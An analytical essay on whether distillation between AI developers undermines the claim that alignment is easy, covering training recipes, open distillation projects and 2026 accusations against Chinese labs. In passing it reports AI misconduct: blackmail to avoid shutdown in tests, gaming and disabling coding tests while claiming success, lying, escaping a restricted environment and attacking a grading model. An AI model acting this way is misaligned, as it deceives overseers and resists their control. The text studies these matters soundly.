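# Does Distillation Undermine the Evidence That Many Developers Have Independently Aligned Their Models?

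## The argument from many developers and the objection to it

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next in a text. Many companies offer assistants that run on such models, including OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini), xAI (Grok), and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI (Kimi). Most of these assistants try to be useful and decline to help with serious harm. Some researchers see this similarity as repeated evidence that alignment, the task of getting an AI system to act as people intend, is easier than researchers once feared. But developers have trained many of these models on the outputs of a few others, so copying may explain much of the similarity.

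"Aligned behaviour" here means helpful, honest and harmless conduct observed in tests and ordinary use. A model can behave this way without anyone knowing what underlying goals it has, if any.

### How developers make an assistant

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the developer feeds the network a very large body of text and adjusts its internal numbers to make it better at predicting the next fragment. The result is a base model, which will continue almost any text in almost any direction. Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* (2026) describes base models as weird in practice, adopting personas, producing toxic passages in character, and giving helpful or unhelpful answers depending on the prompt.

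Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. The developer first trains it to imitate example answers. People, or an AI judge (a model that rates answers), then compare its answers, and further training shifts it toward the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. A developer's recipe is the data, objectives and procedures it uses at this stage.

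Parts of a recipe can be quite small. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, describes how the company dealt with "agentic misalignment", a group of failures in staged tests that includes blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown. The team made some example answers, reinforcement-learning prompts and synthetic data for the reward model. The measured rate of these failures stayed at essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 until Leike wrote in January 2026.

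Synthetic data is training text that a model wrote, rewrote or scored. Distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In an older and narrower sense, which *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026) traces to work by Geoffrey Hinton in 2015, a smaller model learns from the probabilities that a larger one assigns to each possible output. A company that distils a competitor's model today usually has only the finished text, without the probabilities.

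### The optimistic argument

Written out, the argument from many developers runs as follows.

1. Many developers have trained capable language-model assistants.
2. They used different recipes and worked more or less separately.
3. Their models nonetheless show similar aligned behaviour.
4. If aligned behaviour were hard to produce, separate attempts would mostly have missed it.
5. So alignment is easy, at least for systems of this kind.

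Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, is probably the most outspoken defender of the conclusion. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) he wrote that models learn good and bad from pretraining, after which "value learning quickly pushes them into the good attractor". An attractor is a state that a process tends toward from many starting points. He thought "the tools we have now will probably suffice". According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), he left his job in AI safety because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. The article also reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if alignment research makes no further progress.

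Dalrymple, who goes by "davidad" online, gave his reasons in a 2026 dialogue with Vals, *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*. He said that pretraining on human literature already gives a model a fairly good account of what goodness is, and so creates "a very broad basin at the time that post-training begins". The blogger Nicholas Decker goes further in *AI Alignment is the Default*, writing that "an aligned AI is simply a capable one".

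Some of these writers don't rely on the number of developers. Garriga-Alonso argues mostly from experiments. In one, a model acting as a stock trader was under pressure to trade on inside information and hide it. Instructions that clearly forbade or encouraged this moved the rate of misconduct to nearly 0% or 100%. In another, Cundy and Gleave cut a model's rate of lying from 25% to 5% by training it against a lie detector. These results would hold even if half the industry had copied Claude. Decker argues from the purpose of training. The number of developers matters when someone generalizes from a few well-studied models to models in general and treats the existence of many developers as a check on the result.

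*Is Friendly AI an Attractor?* (2025) tested that inference, stating in advance that similar preferences across companies "despite different training pipelines" would support the attractor hypothesis. The author asked 22 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI to rate, from 1 to 5, how much they would want to become more or less honest, deceptive, intelligent and so on, across 173 traits. The author then correlated the answers with hand-assigned scores for how aligned each trait is. The correlation was between 0.51 and 0.73 for the sixteen models from the first four companies, and between 0.04 and 0.34 for xAI's six Grok models. Some of the correlation reflected a preference for pleasant-sounding words. When the author controlled for this, the figures for the four companies shrank by between 31% and 77% but stayed positive, while Grok's turned negative.

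The author concluded that alignment is a target most companies aim for rather than a natural attractor, because an attractor should have drawn in Grok too. A commenter objected that xAI had probably felt the same pull and deliberately trained against it. The author replied that this was possible, but that the pull then can't be that strong. Either way, Grok's divergence shows that a developer can end up somewhere else. The agreement among the other four companies is harder to interpret. The sixteen models represent only four companies, and models from the same company, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5-Mini, are hardly separate attempts. Nothing in the survey shows whether the four companies reached their results independently.

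Leike compares models' behaviour using Anthropic's automated audits, in which one model tries to lure another into misconduct and a third judges the transcript. By this measure Claude improved a great deal between May and November 2025, OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time, and GPT-5.2 scored level with Claude Opus 4.5. Leike also recalls that earlier in the scale-up of reinforcement learning, several companies' models had related problems: Claude Sonnet 3.7 gamed coding tests, OpenAI's o3 lied a lot, and most such models would resort to blackmail in tests. Each team may have solved its own problem, but shared methods would also explain why the models improved around the same time, and the audit scores can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

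Some people dispute the premise that the models behave well. Readers of the forum copy of Garriga-Alonso's post complained of invented quotations and of coding agents that disabled tests and then claimed success. One cited Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model cheated on impossible coding tasks 35% of the time even when prompted not to. Garriga-Alonso has since edited a footnote to call it "naive, perhaps like the rest of the post". The Cosmos Institute essay, which is sympathetic to alignment by default, lists more serious incidents from Anthropic's report on its April 2026 model, Mythos, including an escape from a restricted environment and an attempted attack on the model that was grading its work. Premise 3 therefore holds only in a loose form, which is that the assistants usually behave well and their lapses also look alike.

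### What copying does to the argument

Suppose that ten developers release well-behaved models, but nine of them trained their models on the outputs of the tenth developer's model. The tenth developer found a way to produce a well-behaved model, and the other nine showed that this success carries over to new models. Premise 4 requires separate attempts, so the ten models count as only one attempt.

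The objection targets premise 2, which is hard to check from outside. A contributor to the forum thread *What are good safety standards for open source AIs* notes that developers of "open source" models generally publish the weights and the code to run them, but not the exact training data and often not the training setup. The evidence available from outside is suggestive at best. *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that Kimi K3 sometimes identifies itself as Claude when users ask in English who it is. However, Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes identifies itself as DeepSeek in Chinese.

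There are three explanations for similar behaviour across companies, and they can all be partly true.

One explanation is separate discovery, in which each developer tried to make a decent assistant and found it easy. If so, models whose makers had no access to anyone else's outputs should also behave well. Those models should also differ in their incidental habits, since nothing forces two teams to arrive at the same phrasing or the same odd refusals.

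Another possibility is that a few developers aligned their models and the rest copied them by training on their outputs, either deliberately or because their data included AI-written text. The copies should then pick up incidental habits along with good behaviour. They would be less certain to pick up behaviour that the copied text never showed.

The alignment of different developers' models may have a common cause, because all the developers drew on something that none of them made, above all human writing. Cosmos Institute gives the fullest version of this argument in an essay, saying that a model has to learn the norms that govern arguments, promises and apologies in order to predict them, so post-training only selects from conduct the model has already learned in pretraining. The essay also says it would count against this idea if developers could just as readily align a system whose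 training included no human language, demonstrations or rewards, because human text would then not be contributing much. Dalrymple makes a related contrast with AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned from scratch. He regards it as an example of how to build a cold, amoral optimiser.

A common cause affects the argument differently from copying. If models behave well mainly because they learn from human writing, ten good models are not ten independent findings, because they are all evidence of the same fact about that writing. But that fact would be good news for anyone who trains on human text, including a developer who has never seen Claude's output. The drawback, which Cosmos Institute admits, is that models would inherit the whole range of human behavior, including cutting corners. Published methods are also a common cause, but they are closer to copying because they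 spread what somebody had to discover first.

Selection makes released models more alike under all three explanations. Companies test their models before release and hold back or retrain those that behave badly, so the public mostly sees models that behaved well in testing. Leike writes that early versions of Claude Opus 4 reached record rates of deception in Anthropic's tests, and that the company mitigated most of this before release.

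### Easy to discover, easy to reproduce

"Alignment is easy" conflates two claims. The first is that a working recipe is easy to discover, so that a competent team with no well-behaved model to learn from would soon arrive at training that produces good behaviour. The second is that a known recipe is easy to reproduce, so that a team with a well-behaved model's outputs, or a description of how its makers trained it, can get similar behaviour with modest resources. The second claim can be true when the first is false. A drug, for example, may take a decade and several failures to find, after which any competent factory can make a generic version. We can't infer how hard the research was from the number of factories that make the drug.

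Copying weakens the claim about discovery because it leaves fewer independent attempts to count. If most of the field descends from two or three originals, the evidence about discovery comes only from those, and they were made by well-funded companies whose staff worked on exactly this problem and ran into serious trouble. But copying doesn't show that discovery is hard, since a developer may copy because it is cheaper and might have succeeded alone.

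The same facts support the claim about reproduction. Every developer that distilled a teacher and got a well-behaved student has shown that good behaviour, or at least the visible part of it, survives the transfer. But Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that fitting Claude's outputs into another company's training isn't easy, and that researchers have seen many cases in which a given teacher unexpectedly made the student worse. Developers also have little reason to publicise copies that failed, so the success rate is unknown. Nor is ease of reproduction specific to good conduct. Leike adds in a footnote that the simple interventions that improve Claude could just as well turn it malicious, and that making an evil version with the same abilities "would be pretty easy".

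Successful copies offer some comfort to anyone who fears that a late or careless developer will release a badly behaved assistant, because that worry is about reproduction. The claim about discovery matters more for whether developers can align a new kind of system, for which no well-behaved original exists. Garriga-Alonso partly connects the two claims by proposing that developers use an aligned model X to help supervise and align its successor, X+1, so that nobody has to align a model from scratch. Future alignment would then be a matter of repeated reproduction. But ordinary distillation is only a partial precedent for this, because a developer that copies a competitor is usually catching up with a model at least as strong as its own, while in Garriga-Alonso's proposal a weaker model helps align a stronger one.

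Both claims concern the observed behaviour of present models. A model's good answers are weak evidence about its hidden goals. In the survey behind *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?*, for example, GPT-4o strongly opposed becoming more manipulative, although users had widely criticised it for emotional manipulation. The claims also do not cover systems whose work people can no longer check. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models are "pretty well aligned", which he considers consistent with the title. Leike is optimistic, but he calls the present work alignment "on easy mode" because researchers can still read and understand what the models produce.

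## Training on another model's outputs

How much copying weakens the argument from many developers depends on what each developer took from someone else's model. A teacher model can contribute to a student model's post-training by writing answers, judging answers, or writing the tasks the student practises on. Academic and open-source teams have publicly described all three since 2022. In 2026, American companies and agencies accused Chinese developers of doing the same covertly and at a far larger scale.

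### What a teacher can supply

The teacher's replies to a large set of prompts can serve as the example answers that the student learns to imitate, a step that developers call supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. It uses the same next-fragment prediction as pretraining, on a much smaller and carefully chosen set of texts. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's answer made of fragments $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training adjusts the student to reduce

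$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the student gives to the next fragment. This quantity doesn't separate the substance of an answer from its manner. If the teacher opens with a compliment, hedges its medical advice or turns down a request, the student becomes more likely to do so as well.

A teacher that serves only as an AI judge influences the student less visibly. It scores answers by the student or by a pool of other models, often against a rubric (a written list of criteria), and the scores guide the student's preference training or serve as its reward in reinforcement learning. The student may never be trained on text the teacher wrote, but the standard for a good answer still comes from the teacher.

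The teacher can also write tasks for reinforcement learning, such as programming exercises with tests that check the solution. This probably passes on the least of the teacher's behavior, because the student has to find its own solution. A developer that took only coding exercises from a competitor still had to work out for itself how its assistant should treat people, unlike one that used the competitor's model to judge which answers were honest.

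OpenAI wrote in *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) that a student can also learn from the teacher's reasoning. Many current models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide most of this text because it can contain information that the final answer leaves out.

OpenAI also tested how much the hidden text adds. It started from one pretrained student and trained two versions on a teacher's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. It gave one version the exact reasoning and the other what an ordinary user sees, including summaries of the reasoning. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), the version with the exact reasoning usually did better after the first round of fine-tuning. After further training, it stayed ahead only with the most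 computing OpenAI tried, and with less, the other version did better. So hiding the reasoning limits what a copier gets, but ordinary visible output is still useful training material.

### What open projects disclosed

The method began with a model trained on its own outputs. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), Wang, Kordi and colleagues wrote 175 example tasks by hand and had GPT-3, OpenAI's base model of 2020, produce more in the same style. They filtered out near-duplicates and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the remaining set of about 52,000 instructions with 82,000 worked examples. Its score on a standard set of unseen tasks rose by 33 percentage points, which brought it close to the score of an early OpenAI model trained with human-written instructions. Because GPT-3 generated the data for its own training, no other company's work on assistants entered the data.

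Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford changed that in March 2023 with *Alpaca*. They used nearly the same procedure, but their teacher was text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already post-trained to follow instructions, and their student was the smallest version of LLaMA, a base model from Meta. The 52,000 examples cost less than $500, and fine-tuning took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. In a small blind comparison by the team, Alpaca won 90 times and its teacher 89 times. The comparison covered short, everyday requests, and Alpaca was much weaker than its teacher in other respects. Still, it shows that a team could cheaply reproduce the visible manner of an assistant once someone else had built one.

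A few weeks later, a group led by researchers at Berkeley released Vicuna. They fine-tuned a larger LLaMA model on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted to a sharing site, at a cost of around $300. They used GPT-4 to grade Vicuna and reported that it reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Because OpenAI's models produced both the responses used for training and the grades, the evaluation was poorly suited to finding out whether Vicuna was good in any way that OpenAI's models were not.

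Later in 2023 Cui, Yuan and colleagues built *UltraFeedback*, the best-known collection of AI judgements. They gave each of about 64,000 prompts to four models from a pool of 17, then used GPT-4 to score the roughly 256,000 answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. These criteria cover most of aligned behaviour, apart from harmlessness. Developers who train on UltraFeedback adopt GPT-4's standards for honest and helpful answers.

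Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, did so in *Zephyr* (2023). They started from a base model by the French company Mistral and fine-tuned it on about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. Then they took the highest-scoring answer to each UltraFeedback prompt as the winner $y_w$ and a random other answer as the loser $y_l$, and trained the model to reduce

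$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $p_0$ is the model before this stage, $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the method keeps the model near its starting point. This method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the winning answer more probable relative to the losing one. Zephyr used no new human ratings, but it beat Meta's chat model, which has ten times as many parameters, on a conversation test that GPT-4 again graded. Tunstall and colleagues noted that they had not addressed safety, partly because suitable synthetic data for it is harder to collect.

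More recent open recipes combine these routes. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI published the full data for its Tülu 3 models in November 2024. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 on about 940,000 prompts, some of which came, with their answers, from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o also judged answers for the preference stage. The last stage trained the model on problems with checkable answers, so it didn't need another model as a judge.

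A year later the same institute released Olmo 3, whose reasoning version learned partly from chains of thought by DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ. For the preference stage, the institute paired answers from a large Qwen model, also from Alibaba, with answers from a very small one, assuming the large model's answers would usually be better. This American laboratory, whose records are unusually open, therefore used mainly Chinese models as teachers. If those models had learned from GPT or Claude, they could have passed some of that influence on to Olmo, and this would not show in Olmo's published data.

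None of these projects counts as an independent discovery of how to make a well-behaved assistant, and their developers never claimed otherwise. Their public records do show roughly how much data imitation requires, since between 50,000 and a million examples were enough to make a base model look like its teacher in conversation.

### The accusations of 2026

Companies that sell their models rarely publish such lists, so outsiders rely mostly on reports from the companies whose models were queried. OpenAI has complained about distillation since early 2025. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memo to the US Congress, and Google reported a campaign of over 100,000 requests to its Gemini model (The Decoder, *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*).

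Anthropic published the first detailed figures on 23 February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which attributed over 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax. In a letter to two US senators dated 10 June, Anthropic linked more than 28.8 million further exchanges, between 22 April and 5 June, to Alibaba. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026) describes the letter, which Reuters had seen. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, gives much higher counts.

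| Developer and models | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | none | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI (Kimi) | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu, also called Z.AI (GLM) | none | over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
| Xiaomi (MiMo) | none | over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
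| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |

The September figures total about 190 million, and Alibaba accounts for roughly four fifths of that. The June letter covers some of the same weeks as Alibaba's September figure, so the two probably overlap.

Most of the traffic concerned commercially valuable skills. In February Anthropic listed coding, tool use and agentic reasoning (working through a task in many steps with little supervision) as the main targets. The September report adds long programming projects and, above all, the text of Claude's reasoning. According to Anthropic, Alibaba had Claude write out its reasoning before each answer and used the transcripts for supervised fine-tuning of Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Zhipu sought help with cybersecurity problems. Neither report describes anyone trying to collect Claude's refusals or moral advice, and Anthropic maintains that its safeguards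 do not carry over to models trained on Claude's outputs.

DeepSeek also used Claude as a judge, giving it grading tasks with rubrics so that it served as the reward model for reinforcement learning. Zhipu had Claude judge outputs, score and filter training data, and write tasks with solutions and tests. Xiaomi had it rate answers, reconstruct the programming environments behind recorded sessions, and invent both sides of conversations between a developer and a model. DeepSeek also had Claude write politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders. If Anthropic is right about why DeepSeek wanted these replies, DeepSeek was using Claude to teach its models a norm that Anthropic did not choose.

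Some of the material was more general than the listed targets. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot submitted their users' conversations with their own models to Claude and trained on Claude's replies. SenseTime, another Chinese developer, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, much as Vicuna's makers had collected shared ChatGPT conversations. Replies to real users include advice, corrections, apologies and occasional refusals, so a developer that wanted only coding skill could also have given its model much of Claude's ordinary behavior.

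One allegation affects the evidence for good behaviour more directly. Anthropic says that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and returned Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. It says DeepSeek did the same with selected users of coding tools. If this is true, outsiders who tested "Kimi" or "DeepSeek" through the companies' own services in that period may sometimes have been testing Claude. Researchers who run the published weights on their own machines don't have this problem.

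OpenAI gave its own account of Moonshot on 30 September. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company noticed attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning from 1 July. It saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and had stopped the campaign by 28 July. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot. These numbers are much smaller than Anthropic's, and the attempts did not always succeed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* notes that OpenAI did not give a success rate, name the models involved or say how many of the users had links to Moonshot.

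The US government made the broadest claims. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It says DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (the text fragments that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and think the Chinese government probably knew about it. Their list of what DeepSeek took is also wider than Anthropic's. Besides reasoning and agentic work, it includes creative writing, question answering and "coach/assistant capabilities", which are closer to the everyday manner of an assistant.

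### How well the claims hold up

The accusers all have something to gain. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for export controls on advanced chips. In its February post, it argues that rapid Chinese progress is not evidence that the controls have failed, because that progress depends "in significant part" on American models. The letter about Alibaba reached the senators just before a hearing on AI. For the US government, distillation is part of a larger dispute over trade and technology, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions over distillation.

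Much of the evidence is also private. Anthropic bases its attributions on network addresses, payment patterns, request data that matched the profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and in some cases confirmation from other companies, but it has not released the logs. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical grounds for linking the July campaign to Moonshot and declined to provide any "for security reasons".

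Even complete logs of Claude's outputs wouldn't show which of them, if any, a developer used for training. Anthropic names the Qwen versions that benefited but doesn't explain how it knows. Its case is stronger because MiniMax, during its campaign, moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Ordinary customers also switch to new models, but MiniMax's traffic was highly repetitive, and Anthropic could match its timing to MiniMax's product plans.

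Exchange counts are a poor guide to influence. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges are about 160 times the number of prompts in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, but most of them probably did not become separate training examples. An agent working on a single programming problem can send dozens or hundreds of requests, and developers throw away much of what they collect. Anthropic counted 3 million exchanges for Zhipu over ten days in June, and Zhipu used most of them to clean up text it had already gathered. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek in February are three times what Alpaca needed, though they look negligible in the table. A small set of well-chosen answers or grades could shape an assistant's conduct more than millions of coding transcripts.

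The joint advisory contains verifiable errors. It states that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. Neither can have contributed to the original R1, which the advisory correctly dates to early 2025, or to anything else before mid-2025. DeepSeek released updated versions of R1 and V3 later in 2025, and the agencies may have confused these with the originals. That would explain some of the list, but not the stated dates. The advisory also lists GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI published that model for anyone to download and build on. The advisory is therefore weak evidence about which models were trained on which others' outputs, even if its general picture is right.

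DeepSeek has disputed part of that account. During peer review of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, the company told the reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its base model had been trained on web pages that contained AI-written text. On 9 September 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory as lacking factual and legal grounds and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The ministry's defence of distillation is slightly at odds with a denial that it took place.

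The most contested case is Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Moonshot claimed that K3 performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) described Fable 5 as the most advanced model then widely available. Six days after K3's release, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3, but he did not publish it. The Straits Times' *White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* also quotes Bessent, who said that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models on many Chinese ones. He didn't explain the term, but he may have meant that K3 sometimes calls itself Claude.

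Researchers who doubted Kratsios's claim noted that the two releases were only about 15 days apart. The gap may have been somewhat longer in practice, because Fable 5 already existed in early June (eWeek mentions a restriction on it from 12 June). Either way, Moonshot did not have time to pretrain a large model on Fable's outputs, but it could have added a late round of fine-tuning, which is fast once the data exists. It is therefore plausible that Fable influenced K3, but not that it accounts for most of K3's ability.

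Anthropic's own September report gives little support to the stronger version. According to the report, Moonshot's forwarded requests went overwhelmingly to Claude Opus, an older and weaker line than Fable. The only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up because of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Yet the agencies wrote that same month that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable 5 data for K3. They may have had other sources, but they cite none. OpenAI's July campaign doesn't settle the matter either, because its two busiest days came more than a week after K3's release. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in July that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models.

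Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, the design of the network. Even if that is true, K3 could have learned much of its conduct from Claude. A better architecture lets a model learn more from the same data, but the way an assistant treats its users comes largely from the data its developer uses in post-training.

The accusations make a convincing case that several Chinese developers collected Claude's outputs in bulk, but a much weaker one for how much of any particular model comes from those outputs. The bulk collection alone means that nobody outside these companies can now count the Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek, GLM, MiMo and MiniMax models as independent attempts at alignment without seeing their training data.

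### What Western developers have admitted

The clearest admission from a large American developer came in court in late April 2026, when Elon Musk was asked during his lawsuit against OpenAI whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. He replied that "generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies" and, when pressed, that xAI had "partly" done so, according to a New York Times account relayed by TechRound. He later said it was standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. Techlusive's *Elon Musk reveals xAI relied on OpenAI models “partly” to train Grok* (2026) notes that companies rarely say this openly. "Partly" could mean anything from a few thousand test questions to a large part of Grok's post-training, and "validate" suggests that xAI sometimes used OpenAI's models as judges.

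His testimony complicates the survey in *Is Friendly AI an Attractor?*, where the Grok models were the outliers. If xAI did train Grok on OpenAI's outputs, Grok still didn't acquire the stated preferences of an OpenAI model. Perhaps xAI used too few of the outputs, used them only for technical skills, or trained away some of the traits Grok picked up from them. In any of these cases, a developer can train on another model's outputs and still produce an assistant with a different character, so such training alone doesn't prove that the two models' good behaviour has a single source.

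Some Western companies have distilled other companies' models with permission or without controversy. Microsoft, which has long had privileged access to OpenAI's models, wrote in its *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) that earlier Phi models had largely distilled GPT-4. Every large developer also distils its own models into smaller ones, as Anthropic acknowledges in the post that accuses others.

There is no comparable admission or detailed accusation that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trained their main models on each other's outputs. Their terms of use restrict such training, and each had a strong model early enough to need it less. This is weak evidence that they didn't do it, since none of them publishes its full training data and Musk's remark about what AI companies generally do may well apply to them. Still, if any developers built their models independently, these three are the most likely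 to have done so.

### China after the crackdown

The best evidence that the practice is common in China comes from Chinese researchers. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for an investigation of 17 November 2026, which The Straits Times ran as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They found that distillation from American models had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, with software to automate it and specialist workers to prepare the material.

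The papers resemble the open Western ones in scale. In November 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to train a large Qwen model. In April 2025 researchers at Alibaba described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan reported in a February 2026 paper that they had used GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up a programming problem. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method appeals because a team pays for one expensive answer and can train on it many times.

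These documents corroborate the general charge without relying on Anthropic's logs or American intelligence. However, they mostly concern smaller or specialised models and don't show what went into the flagship versions of Qwen or Kimi. A US official told Reuters that the US government regards large-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have caught up, but two people who know the Chinese developers' operations said it was one of several factors, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Shanghai team had warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs.

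Countermeasures offer a rough test of how much the developers depend on distillation, since blocking it should have little effect on them if they depend on it only marginally. Anthropic now shows only a summary of Claude's reasoning and has improved its systems for detecting and blocking bulk collection. OpenAI ran automated attacks against its own defences and reports that the average success rate at recovering hidden reasoning from an earlier prompt fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra. The agencies go further in their advisory and recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make them less useful for training.

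A second Reuters report, of 27 November, carried by The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, suggests that the measures have had an effect. It cites people familiar with the companies, who say that Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because of better safeguards against distillation, and that the safeguards have also slowed Moonshot. The sources are anonymous, and neither company answered Reuters' questions. A new American rule on overseas data centres is another possible cause, but it took effect only on 19 November, so it explains future delays better than past ones. Z.AI still released GLM-5.4 that month, using an existing model and a new design. The companies seem to need American outputs to keep up their pace, but this doesn't show that they couldn't build a model without them.

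One of the sources told Reuters that Moonshot has responded by distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. Future versions of Kimi may therefore be trained on the outputs of four or more American models, which would make it harder to tell which one a given behavior came from.

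## AI text in web data and shared training methods

A developer that never queries a competitor's model can still produce an assistant that resembles that model. The web pages it collects for pretraining include conversations with earlier chatbots and much writing about them. Its engineers use methods that other companies published, and some used to work at those companies. All large language models also learn from human writing. These connections make developers less independent in different ways, and some weaken the argument from many developers more than others.

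### Assistants in the pretraining data

Since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people have posted its answers on forums, quoted them in articles and mocked its refusals. Companies that gather web text pick up these pages too, as DeepSeek said it had done for its base model. AI-written text that enters training data unintentionally is called contamination. A base model trained to predict such pages also learns how AI assistants talk and which requests they refuse.

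Descriptions of assistants can have a similar effect. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although the training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

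Marks and colleagues at Anthropic explain such results with an idea they credit to several earlier writers. To predict text well during pretraining, a model has to predict how the people in it will behave. For example, given the opening of a story in which Linda asks an ex-colleague, David, to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had David write a lukewarm reference. By the end of pretraining, a model can write as a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional robots and earlier chatbots.

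The text in a base model's context determines which role it plays. In 2021, Anthropic researchers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before a user's question, and a base model continued in the assistant's role without further training.

Post-training makes the selection permanent. Each training example pairs a prompt $x$ with an answer $y$, and on this account it favours the kinds of character who would give that answer. In simplified form,

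$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\,P(y \mid x, c)$$

where $c$ is a character and $P(c)$ is the weight it had before the example. Marks and colleagues compare this to Bayesian updating but think a strict version of the comparison goes beyond the evidence. It does explain one strange finding. Models trained to slip security flaws into code, in response to ordinary requests, began to express a desire to harm people. When researchers changed the requests so that they asked for insecure code, this didn't happen. Someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious, while someone who writes bad code on request is just following instructions.

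AI text in web data changes $P(c)$. If the data contains many of ChatGPT's answers, a polite, cautious assistant already has a high weight before a company begins post-training, and a few thousand example answers may be enough to select it. Two companies with their own staff and raters could then produce assistants with much the same character without either company using the other's model. Marks and colleagues think information about earlier chatbots already influences current assistants in this way.

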